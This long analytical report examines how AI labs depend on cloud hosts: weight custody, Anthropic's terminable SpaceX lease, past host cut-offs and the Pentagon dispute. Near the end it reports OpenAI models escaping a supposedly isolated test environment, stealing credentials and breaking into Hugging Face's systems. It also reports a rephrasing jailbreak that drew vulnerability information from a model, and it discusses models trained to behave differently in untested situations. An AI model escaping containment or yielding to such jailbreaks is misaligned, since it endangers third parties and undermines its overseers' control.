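A host that wanted to compete would use the model to help train a successor. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of whether it could keep up. Suppose the host has twice the lab's research compute but a quarter of its effective research labour, because it runs the same AI with fewer good people to direct it. It would progress at about 64% of the lab's pace. After a year in which the lab's efficiency improved 36-fold, the host's would have improved about tenfold, and it would need nearly four times as much computing power as the lab to train an equally good model. To match the lab's pace from the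 start, it would need about 5.4 times the lab's research compute.

A large cloud company might manage that, particularly if the lab had just lost those same chips, but it would have to take them away from paying customers. The formula also overstates the host's prospects, because it assumes both sides have equally good AI labour, while the lab's models would keep improving. The host could keep up only if it soon trained successors about as good as the lab's, and it would still be trying to learn how to do that.

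Kaplan offers some support for both sides. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that in about a month. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all find that much computing power, so they would lack only the training recipe, and they would learn more of it from the lab's training code and experimental results than from its weights. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. Even with a poor recipe, a host with many chips is in a better position to improve than a startup that has a good recipe but few chips.

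In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives another reason to worry less about stolen weights. He points out that if models need a lot of computing power each time they do their best work, the weights are worth less to anyone who can't afford to run them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. If this rough figure is anywhere near right, a criminal gang with a copy of Claude would get little of what Anthropic gets from it. Ord's point applies much less to a host, which already has the chips. If anything, the high cost of running models makes the large cloud companies stand out more among the possible thieves.

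Weights become outdated, but this mostly protects a lab that has already left its host. A host that keeps the lab as a customer receives new weights with each release, so its copy never gets very old. Microsoft gets these weights openly, through its licence. A host without such a licence that was willing to steal would gain more from quietly copying each new model than from one theft that ended the relationship.

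## Anthropic at SpaceX's Colossus: renting from a rival on 90 days' notice

Anthropic also rents chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose AI division makes the competing chatbot Grok. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year from December 2026, slightly more than its average yearly minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined. Anthropic can leave those three hosts only if they breach their contracts, but either side can end the SpaceX agreements without giving a reason.

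### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power. Elon Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but he now wrote that "nobody set off my evil detector" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

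Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. Its core services were working only about 99.1% of the time, according to Ji (2026) in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. That is almost 80 hours of downtime a year, while the industry's best standard allows about five minutes. Anthropic used the new chips to raise usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code, and for businesses that connect their software to its Opus models.

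Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok. It later moved training to a larger site, Colossus 2, and Grok had too few users to use all of the old one's capacity. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a well-known tenant helped it present itself to investors as a cloud company.

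Chkaiban expected the lease to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. By then the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips across both sites, but Anthropic would still pay roughly $5.30 per chip per hour, about three times what Chkaiban's estimate implied. Some of the chips at Colossus 2 are newer and cost more, and Anthropic probably also paid extra to get working machines immediately.

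### How the terms changed between June and October

SpaceX first said the deal would run to May 2029 and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. On May 28 Musk called it a 180-day lease. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the chips back if computing power became very scarce.

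SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, explains the 180 days. Neither side could give notice during the first three months, and the notice period added another 90 days. Either company could therefore have ended the agreement by early November 2026.

Instead they enlarged the deal, and by September its maximum had risen to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic's October prospectus put the maximum at $120.5 billion under two agreements. The terms in this table come from the two companies' filings, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

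| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December |
| Total if neither side leaves | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | 2029, month not stated |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
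| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | April 1 to May 1, 2027, and May 30 to June 29, 2027 |

The 2027 exit dates are ranges because Anthropic disclosed only the months in which the locked periods end. If the first period ends on January 1 and a company gives notice that day, the agreement ends on April 1. If the period ends on January 31, the agreement can end on May 1 at the earliest. For the period that ends in March, the earliest exit date is between May 30 and June 29.

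Most of the $120.5 billion therefore depends on both companies choosing to continue. If either gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay the full rate for four to seven months from December. That would total between $12 billion and $22 billion, depending on how the monthly payment is split between the two agreements.

### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

When the companies announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that hurt humanity. Taken literally, this would let the head of a competing AI company decide whether Claude is safe enough to keep running on SpaceX's chips. Roytburg noted that the companies' announcement had not mentioned such a right, and that it was unclear whether the contract included one.

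No published term supports Musk's statement. The termination right that SpaceX and Anthropic describe in their prospectuses requires 90 days' notice and isn't tied to harm. Neither company has published the agreements, so they could contain a harm clause. But Anthropic would have had good reason to warn investors if a rival could take away much of its computing power on such vague grounds.

SpaceX has little need for a harm clause, because it can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Suppose Musk decides in April 2027 that Claude is harming humanity. If he relied on a harm clause, Anthropic could dispute in court what counts as harm and whether Claude had caused it. He could instead give notice without explanation, which would leave Anthropic no accusation to contest. SpaceX's lawyers have told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that either party may end the contract this way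 "without adverse contractual consequences".

A harm clause would mainly help SpaceX during the locked periods, when it can't give notice, or if a model were doing serious damage and SpaceX wanted the machines back without waiting 90 days. Like any host, SpaceX could switch the machines off at any time, but without such a clause it would probably be breaking its contract.

Musk would effectively decide whether SpaceX gives notice. He is its chief executive and chairman, and the company's *Form S-1* (2026) warned investors that he would control the election of its board. His statements about Anthropic on X therefore matter more than such posts usually do, though they don't bind him. By July he was promising not to sabotage Anthropic and acknowledging its lead in AI, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, gave the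 deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and attributed his remaining doubt to Musk, who "can change his mind."

### The argument that SpaceX could cancel and raise the price

SpaceX could also use the exit right to bargain. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast on November 8 that SpaceX could wait until data-center capacity became scarce, cancel the agreements, and offer Anthropic new ones at two to three times the price. He thought Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept.

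Palihapitiya expected a shortage because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centers and slow their construction, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). In Texas, for example, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approving new ones. In a shortage, companies that already owned working data centers could charge more.

Anthropic's delivery schedule supports his argument. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic expects its longer-term commitments to other suppliers to cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. At the full rate, the SpaceX chips would cost $37 billion a year, about 45% of the combined total. Anthropic has arranged another $213.8 billion of capacity that depends on suppliers' financing, approvals or other conditions, but it expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. SpaceX can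 give notice months before most of the conditional capacity arrives. Anthropic couldn't build a replacement in 90 days either. Musk says that SpaceX needs eight or nine months to open a data center and that competitors usually need two and a half years.

Google's deal with SpaceX is also some evidence that other customers would pay more than Anthropic. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $8,400 per chip, while Anthropic paid about $3,800 per chip under the June terms. Google may be getting newer and faster chips, which could explain much of the difference.

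Even so, doubling or tripling the price looks too ambitious. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. It would owe SpaceX $6.2 billion a month at double the price and $9.3 billion at triple, both more than that revenue. Anthropic is growing quickly and could afford more by the spring. But if SpaceX asked for more than Anthropic could earn from the chips, Anthropic would do better to give them up and tighten its customers' usage limits.

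Replying on X to a video shared by the AI commentator Rohan Paul, Musk wrote that both companies bear risk. If computing power becomes plentiful and cheap, SpaceX's revenue will fall too, and he thought neither company should complain about how the bet turned out. He is right about the contract, since Anthropic could also give notice and ask for a discount. Musk's expansion plans would make that more likely. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and that Musk is confident it can add about 10 gigawatts in 2027. Asked about reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, he said that SpaceX would gladly take the chips back but that he expected the opposite.

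SpaceX would lose rent until it found new tenants, while Anthropic would have to turn away customers, who could switch to a competitor within days and might not return.

### Whether SpaceX could replace Anthropic

SpaceX reported that a buyer it named only as "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, up from 19.5% in the second quarter. According to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter. The figures are consistent with that identification. Customer B paid about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and December rates, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering chips. Anthropic also reported spending $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the quarter, almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX.

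According to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, the only other customer that supplied more than 10% of SpaceX's revenue accounted for 16.6%, and it may be several government agencies counted together. Musk expects SpaceX's revenue to reach an annual rate of more than $100 billion in December. Anthropic would still account for over a third of that.

SpaceX has argued to the SEC that it doesn't depend on Anthropic. In May the SEC's staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the agreements with its prospectus. US rules require a company to file a contract, even a routine one, if its business is "substantially dependent" on that contract. SpaceX's lawyers answered on June 1 that the 90-day exit was inconsistent with such dependence. They added that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

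The claim about other customers was reasonable in June. Google signed its contract that month, and the startup Reflection AI also rents from SpaceX. In late November Musk said that Google wanted still more compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). But Anthropic's payments have more than doubled since June, to over three times Google's. To replace them, SpaceX would need several very large tenants at about the same time. OpenAI is one of the few companies that could use so many chips, and Musk took it to court this year. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from the start of 2027.

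Using the chips for Grok would be a poor financial substitute for renting them out. SpaceX told investors that it needed many more AI chips than it could get, so it would certainly find a use for them. But *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined some internal AI projects and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips.

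How easily SpaceX could find new tenants also depends on why Anthropic left. If SpaceX cancelled during a shortage, as Palihapitiya imagines, other buyers would be waiting, but if Anthropic left because chips had become cheap, SpaceX would be competing with every other host for tenants. SpaceX's reliance on Anthropic therefore protects Anthropic well against a cut-off in an ordinary market, but much less well in a shortage, when Anthropic would need that protection most.

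SpaceX could also survive a gap between tenants. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, which is more than 16 months of Anthropic's payments at the full rate. SpaceX earns money from satellites and rocket launches too.

SpaceX's other tenants might restrain it more. Google's and Reflection AI's contracts have similar exit clauses, so if SpaceX cancelled Anthropic's agreements in order to double the price, both companies would expect the same treatment. They would probably ask for longer terms or look for another host. Unless the shortage is severe, a moderate price rise in 2027 seems more likely than the one Palihapitiya described.

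### Who can reach the weights at Colossus

In May, Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). SpaceX's machines must therefore hold finished Claude weights whenever they run the model for users. If Anthropic has kept to that plan, the machines probably don't hold its training data, experimental results or most of its training code. But Brown said this before the deal grew, and Anthropic may have started training there since.

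In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" that provide "access to compute capacity". The wording sounds like an ordinary rental, in which Anthropic runs its own software and controls the logins, rather than an arrangement like Amazon's Bedrock.

Neither company has said publicly which SpaceX employees can reach the machines, who holds the keys, or whether confidential computing is on. SpaceX's AI division has adopted Nvidia's version of it, so Anthropic may be able to use it on at least some of the chips. Nvidia would then vouch for the AI chips, whereas Amazon and Google have to vouch for their own. Even then, SpaceX could attempt the physical attacks researchers demonstrated in 2025.

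According to the same passage, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents chips. Some of SpaceX's staff therefore have both a use for Claude's weights and the skill to run them. All eleven of xAI's other co-founders had left by late May, which makes a rival's finished model more tempting but a successor harder for SpaceX to develop. If SpaceX stole the weights, it would risk $37 billion a year in rent from Anthropic, and it couldn't openly sell the copy.

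The 90-day notice period gives the weights some protection, because Anthropic has three months to move its work and erase its files if either company ends the agreements normally. But if SpaceX shut Anthropic out without warning, any copies on the drives would stay in the building. SpaceX might be able to read them unless Anthropic had encrypted them and kept the key elsewhere.

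## Customers cut off: Parler, an Israeli military unit and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

SpaceX has not cut off Anthropic, and no host is publicly known to have cut off any leading lab, but cloud companies have cut off other customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and in September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military unit was using. The public record of both cases shows how quickly a host can act and what the customer can do about it. In 2026 the US government came close to using hosts against a lab when it told every company that sells to the military to stop doing business with Anthropic.

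### What the standard terms allow

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes the contract that covers customers who have not negotiated their own. The June 2026 version gives AWS several ways to cut off a customer, most of which take effect immediately.

| Reason | What Amazon may do | Notice | Customer's access to its stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reason | End the contract | 30 days | 30 more days, if the customer has paid its bills |
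| Security risk, possible legal liability, possible fraud, serious breach, unpaid bills or insolvency | Suspend some or all services | Immediate | No promise |
| The same problems, if the customer can't fix them or hasn't done so within 30 days of a suspension | End the contract | Immediate | No promise |
| A law or a government request | End the contract | Immediate | No promise |

Amazon decides whether one of these reasons applies, and only has to decide "reasonably". The reasons are also broad, since almost any large customer does something that could expose its host to a lawsuit.

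As the last row shows, Amazon may close a customer's account if a government merely requests it. Amazon promises not to give a government the customer's data unless the law or a binding order requires it, so under these terms an official would need less legal authority to stop a lab's service than to obtain its weights.

A customer that sued afterwards would probably recover little. To the extent the law allows, neither side is liable to the other for lost profits, lost customers, the value of stored data or downtime. Total damages can't exceed what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. A lab that spent $11 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's average minimum commitment to Amazon, would have a high cap, but most of its losses would be excluded.

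Google's and Microsoft's standard terms have differed mainly in their deadlines. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy before suspending the account, though it can act at once to protect its systems or obey the law. It can also end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. Microsoft's usual notice period is 60 days, and it may suspend a service while the customer is in serious breach.

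Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which can be very different. Under a 2021 agreement called Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon can't suspend Israel's access to their clouds even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to leaked documents described in a Guardian investigation and excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials asked for this protection because they expected the companies to come under pressure to withdraw.

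A negotiated contract can also make a cut-off worse for the customer. Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples* includes an addendum for a customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount. If Amazon ended such a contract because of a lab's breach, the lab would have to pay Amazon a "Return Amount" in addition to losing its machines.

The hosting contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic are not public, apart from a few terms such as SpaceX's 90-day exit. The labs probably obtained longer notice than a small customer gets, since they have to promise reliable service to their own users. In the Nimbus contract with Israel, Amazon and Google gave up the right to suspend service altogether, and a lab that buys far more computing than Israel does might have asked for the same.

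### Parler and Amazon

Parler started in 2018 as a lightly moderated competitor to Twitter and ran its app and website on Amazon's cloud. By January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Amazon said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts that encouraged violence. Parler said Amazon had seemed happy with its efforts to deal with them, but it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

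On January 6, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. On January 9, Amazon emailed Parler that it would suspend the company's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, which it did. The email gave Parler less than two days to find another host for a service with millions of users.

Parler sued the next morning and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have restored its service until the court decided the case. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favored an injunction. Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request on January 21.

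Parler's main contract argument was that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. The contract did include that period, but the next clause let Amazon end the contract immediately whenever it had a right to suspend, and any breach gave it that right. Parler never denied that posts on its site broke Amazon's rules. It also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, which it said had the same kind of posts. It produced no evidence of an agreement, and Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's feed.

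Parler told the court that it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that the threat of going out of business can count as irreparable harm, but Parler had weakened its case by admitting that damages could make up for much of its loss. She also rejected the idea that, two weeks after the riot, the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent posts.

Amazon has since narrowed the termination clause it relied on against Parler. It can now end a contract immediately for a breach only if the customer can't fix the breach or hasn't fixed it within 30 days of being suspended. The change would hardly have helped Parler, because Amazon can still suspend a customer first, and a suspended site looks the same to users as a closed one.

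Parler was offline for about five weeks. On the day of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones page, run through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It had said publicly that it expected to be back by the end of January, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*, and it complained that Amazon's rejection had scared off other hosts. Parler returned on February 15, after SkySilk, a small hosting company, agreed to host it. Amazon did not cause all the damage, because Apple and Google had also removed Parler's app from their stores.

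A lab with no other host would probably need more than five weeks to get back online. Parler needed ordinary servers, which were easy to find once a company agreed to rent them out. A lab would need tens of thousands of AI chips, which are scarce. On the other hand, hosts avoided Parler because of its reputation, and many would gladly take OpenAI or Anthropic as a tenant.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

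Microsoft moved much more slowly against Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Israel was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations, and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use.

On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry. A host can therefore withdraw particular services without losing the customer.

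Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but never opened the ministry's data because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They found support for parts of The Guardian's story, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the review ended in 2026 without anyone at Microsoft or the law firm having examined the recordings.

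A host could treat a lab the same way. Microsoft acted on billing records and a newspaper's sources, so a host can decide to stop serving a customer without reading its data.

Israel seems to have moved its data during the seven weeks between The Guardian's report and the cut-off. The Guardian's sources said Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands had held up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls, and that the data appeared to have left the country within days of the report. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services* adds that Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military would comment. All Israel News cites an Israeli journalist who said the unit had prepared in advance and was still operating.

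The move may not have been complete. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* described court filings from an American prosecution that relies on six recorded phone calls. A representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that Israel had been unable to reach the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. The filings don't establish that Microsoft deleted the recordings. If the account is right, an intelligence service with weeks of warning still left behind files it later needed.

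A lab could more easily save its most valuable files. A two-terabyte model is one four-thousandth the size of the archive in the Netherlands, and a lab could copy it elsewhere in under an hour over a fast connection. Training data and records of past experiments would take longer to copy, and the lab would still need somewhere to run the model.

Israel does not appear to have sued Microsoft. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that defence units have instead moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, which can't suspend their service under Nimbus. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale.

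### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic's hosts

The dispute between Anthropic and the US military began over the use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, citing national security, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

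On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

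Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors and share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Oracle. Taken literally, the ban would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft each choose between the military and Anthropic. If all three had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost most of its machines and its largest sales channels at once, so the government could have shut down most of the company's business without sending anyone to a data center. SpaceX, which became a host in May, is also a defence contractor.

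The hosts would also have lost a great deal. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three companies now come to about 30 times the ceiling of the shared Pentagon contract. But hosts of that size also need the government's goodwill for things like merger approvals and export licences, so they might not have decided on revenue alone.

It never had to, because the government soon gave up the literal reading. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The restriction would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on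 a particular military project. If a contractor may use Claude for its commercial work, it is hard to see how the designation could forbid that contractor from renting machines to Anthropic.

All three hosts kept Anthropic as a customer. In early March each said that Claude would remain available on its cloud for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google also agreed that month to buy more Anthropic shares, and Anthropic's current minimum commitments to all three companies began after the ban.

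This is fairly good evidence that large hosts won't abandon a lab because of a legally doubtful threat, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if a court upheld a clear order to stop. Amazon's standard terms would let it comply with such an order the same day.

### Who could alter Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the case went to two courts. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the judge in California blocked the designation made under a defence procurement law on March 26. Anthropic had to challenge the other designation, made under the Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

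The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Its *Order* (2026) lists the three judges as Henderson, Katsas and Rao. According to MeriTalk, they wrote that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm". They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The risk to Anthropic might have looked greater if the hosts had obeyed the original ban.

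Much of the argument was about control of the models. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could change or disable Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, told the California court in a sworn statement in March that this was impossible. He said that Anthropic's employees could not log in to the military's systems and had no remote off switch. To install an updated model, Anthropic would need the approval of both the government and the cloud provider, reportedly Amazon.

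If Ramasamy was right, the Pentagon and Amazon could stop Claude on the classified network, but Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic would have no login to the machines that run its model, as on Amazon's Bedrock. This lack of access was supposed to reassure the military.

But his statement mainly answered the fear that Anthropic would interfere with a copy the military already had. Anthropic also trains the next version, and could in principle train it to refuse certain tasks or to behave differently in situations the military's tests did not cover. The right to approve updates gives limited protection against this, since nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will behave. Anthropic could also stop supplying updates, and the military's copy would gradually fall behind. In April the appeals judges had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after it delivered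 them.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The argument has some force, because the risk is real even if Anthropic never intends to use that ability. But it would apply equally to OpenAI, Google or any other company that trains models for the military. Anthropic differed from them in that it had publicly disagreed with the government over how the military should use the models.

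The California court, by contrast, found in August that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In its summary judgment order, it called the evidence behind the Pentagon's actions "slim". The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November, the September ruling still stood.

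The Pentagon's move away from Claude gives a rough idea of how long a large user needs to switch suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June, about three and a half months after the ban, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Switching models is easier than moving a lab's training to new chips, but the Pentagon also has slower procedures than most companies, so a lab could need more or less time than the Pentagon did.

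### The export-control order of June 2026

The government's next move did not require help from hosts. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

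Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

A single letter to Anthropic therefore stopped the models on every cloud. To do the same through the hosts, the government would have had to order several companies to act, and some might have gone to court. The hosts would also have had trouble blocking only two models on machines that Anthropic runs itself, because they can't see which model is running. They could have shut down whole clusters, but that would have taken older Claude models offline too. Managed services such as Bedrock are an exception, and Amazon presumably had to help remove any copies there.

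A government would have more reason to go through a host if the lab refused to obey, or if someone was running stolen weights on rented chips. Some proposals for AI regulation would give hosts a regular role in enforcement.

One of Anthropic's hosts may still have prompted the June order. According to press reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon reportedly took this finding to the White House, and the order followed. Some reports suggest Amazon told Anthropic first.

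Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for any model that writes secure code.

Amazon's motives are hard to judge. It owned a large stake in Anthropic, and Roytburg attributes more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to that investment. This makes sabotage unlikely, and Amazon may just have found the results alarming. The analyst David Linthicum was more suspicious, because Amazon also sells competing models and "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe, another analyst, thought Amazon had little to lose if the leading lab stumbled, because Amazon was losing the race itself.

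Custody had little to do with this. By Roytburg's account, Amazon's researchers only had to ask the model questions, as any customer could, and didn't need access to the weights or the servers. But the White House was probably more willing to listen to Amazon than to an ordinary customer. If the reports are accurate, a host contributed to the shutdown of a lab's best model without breaking any hosting contract.

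The dispute soon eased. After a meeting at the G7 summit in June, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. RUSI reports that the company and the White House began working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in AI models. By November Anthropic was offering a successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The order also worried foreign governments and companies that use American models. Microsoft had already tried to reassure European customers in 2025 by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. No host has publicly made a similar promise to an AI lab.

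### A host has yet to cut off a frontier lab

In July 2026 OpenAI gave its hosts a plausible reason to suspend it when it disclosed that several of its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and got out of the test environment.

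Amazon's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use of the cloud "poses a security risk" to any third party, as an attack on another company's servers surely would. OpenAI has its own contracts, and it isn't public whose machines it used for the test, but none of its hosts is known to have suspended it. OpenAI had reported the incident itself and could stop the tests, so a suspension might only have interrupted ChatGPT. But Amazon gave Parler less than two days' notice because of what Parler's users had written. Hosts are probably more patient with a customer that pays them billions of dollars a year.

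If a host cut off a lab, the lab would probably have a better case than Parler had. The lab might not have broken its contract, in which case the host would need some other right to stop serving it. The lab could also argue that money would not make up for falling behind other labs in building better models. A judge might well agree, particularly if the host stood to gain because it had a competing model.

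The lab would still have to survive until the judge ruled. Parler waited ten days for a decision, and a company that sells AI to businesses could lose many customers in that time. An injunction would also be hard to enforce if the host claimed technical problems or said the machines were unsafe to restart. If the government had asked for the cut-off, the host could point to a clause like Amazon's, which requires no court order.

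## OpenAI's move beyond Azure: how quickly a lab can change hosts

A cut-off does lasting harm only if the lab can't soon run its models elsewhere. OpenAI's recent history is the best evidence of how long that takes. Until 2024 it ran its models on Microsoft's Azure, and it now also uses Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. But Azure kept running while OpenAI added these hosts, so its experience is better evidence of how fast a lab can expand into new data centers than of how fast it could leave an old one in an emergency.

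### The steps of a move

The weights are the easiest thing to move. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry two terabytes of weights in 160 seconds. A training checkpoint might be seven times as large and take about 20 minutes. But the limits a lab sets on outgoing data to slow down thieves could make either transfer take weeks. A lab that wants to be ready for a cut-off therefore needs a copy at another host in advance, or a faster route that its security staff can open.

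Training data takes longer to transfer, but still only hours or days. Twenty trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, take up about 80 terabytes as plain text and would cross the same link in under two hours. Ten petabytes of images, video and raw web pages would take nine days.

Finding spare chips is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s, of which OpenAI used about 1.7 million. Replacing 30% of OpenAI's chips would have taken about 3% of the world's supply, and other companies were already using nearly all the chips that OpenAI wasn't. By Epoch AI's estimate, new chips start working six weeks to six months after Nvidia sells them, and only if a building with enough power is ready. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global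 Data Center Hub.

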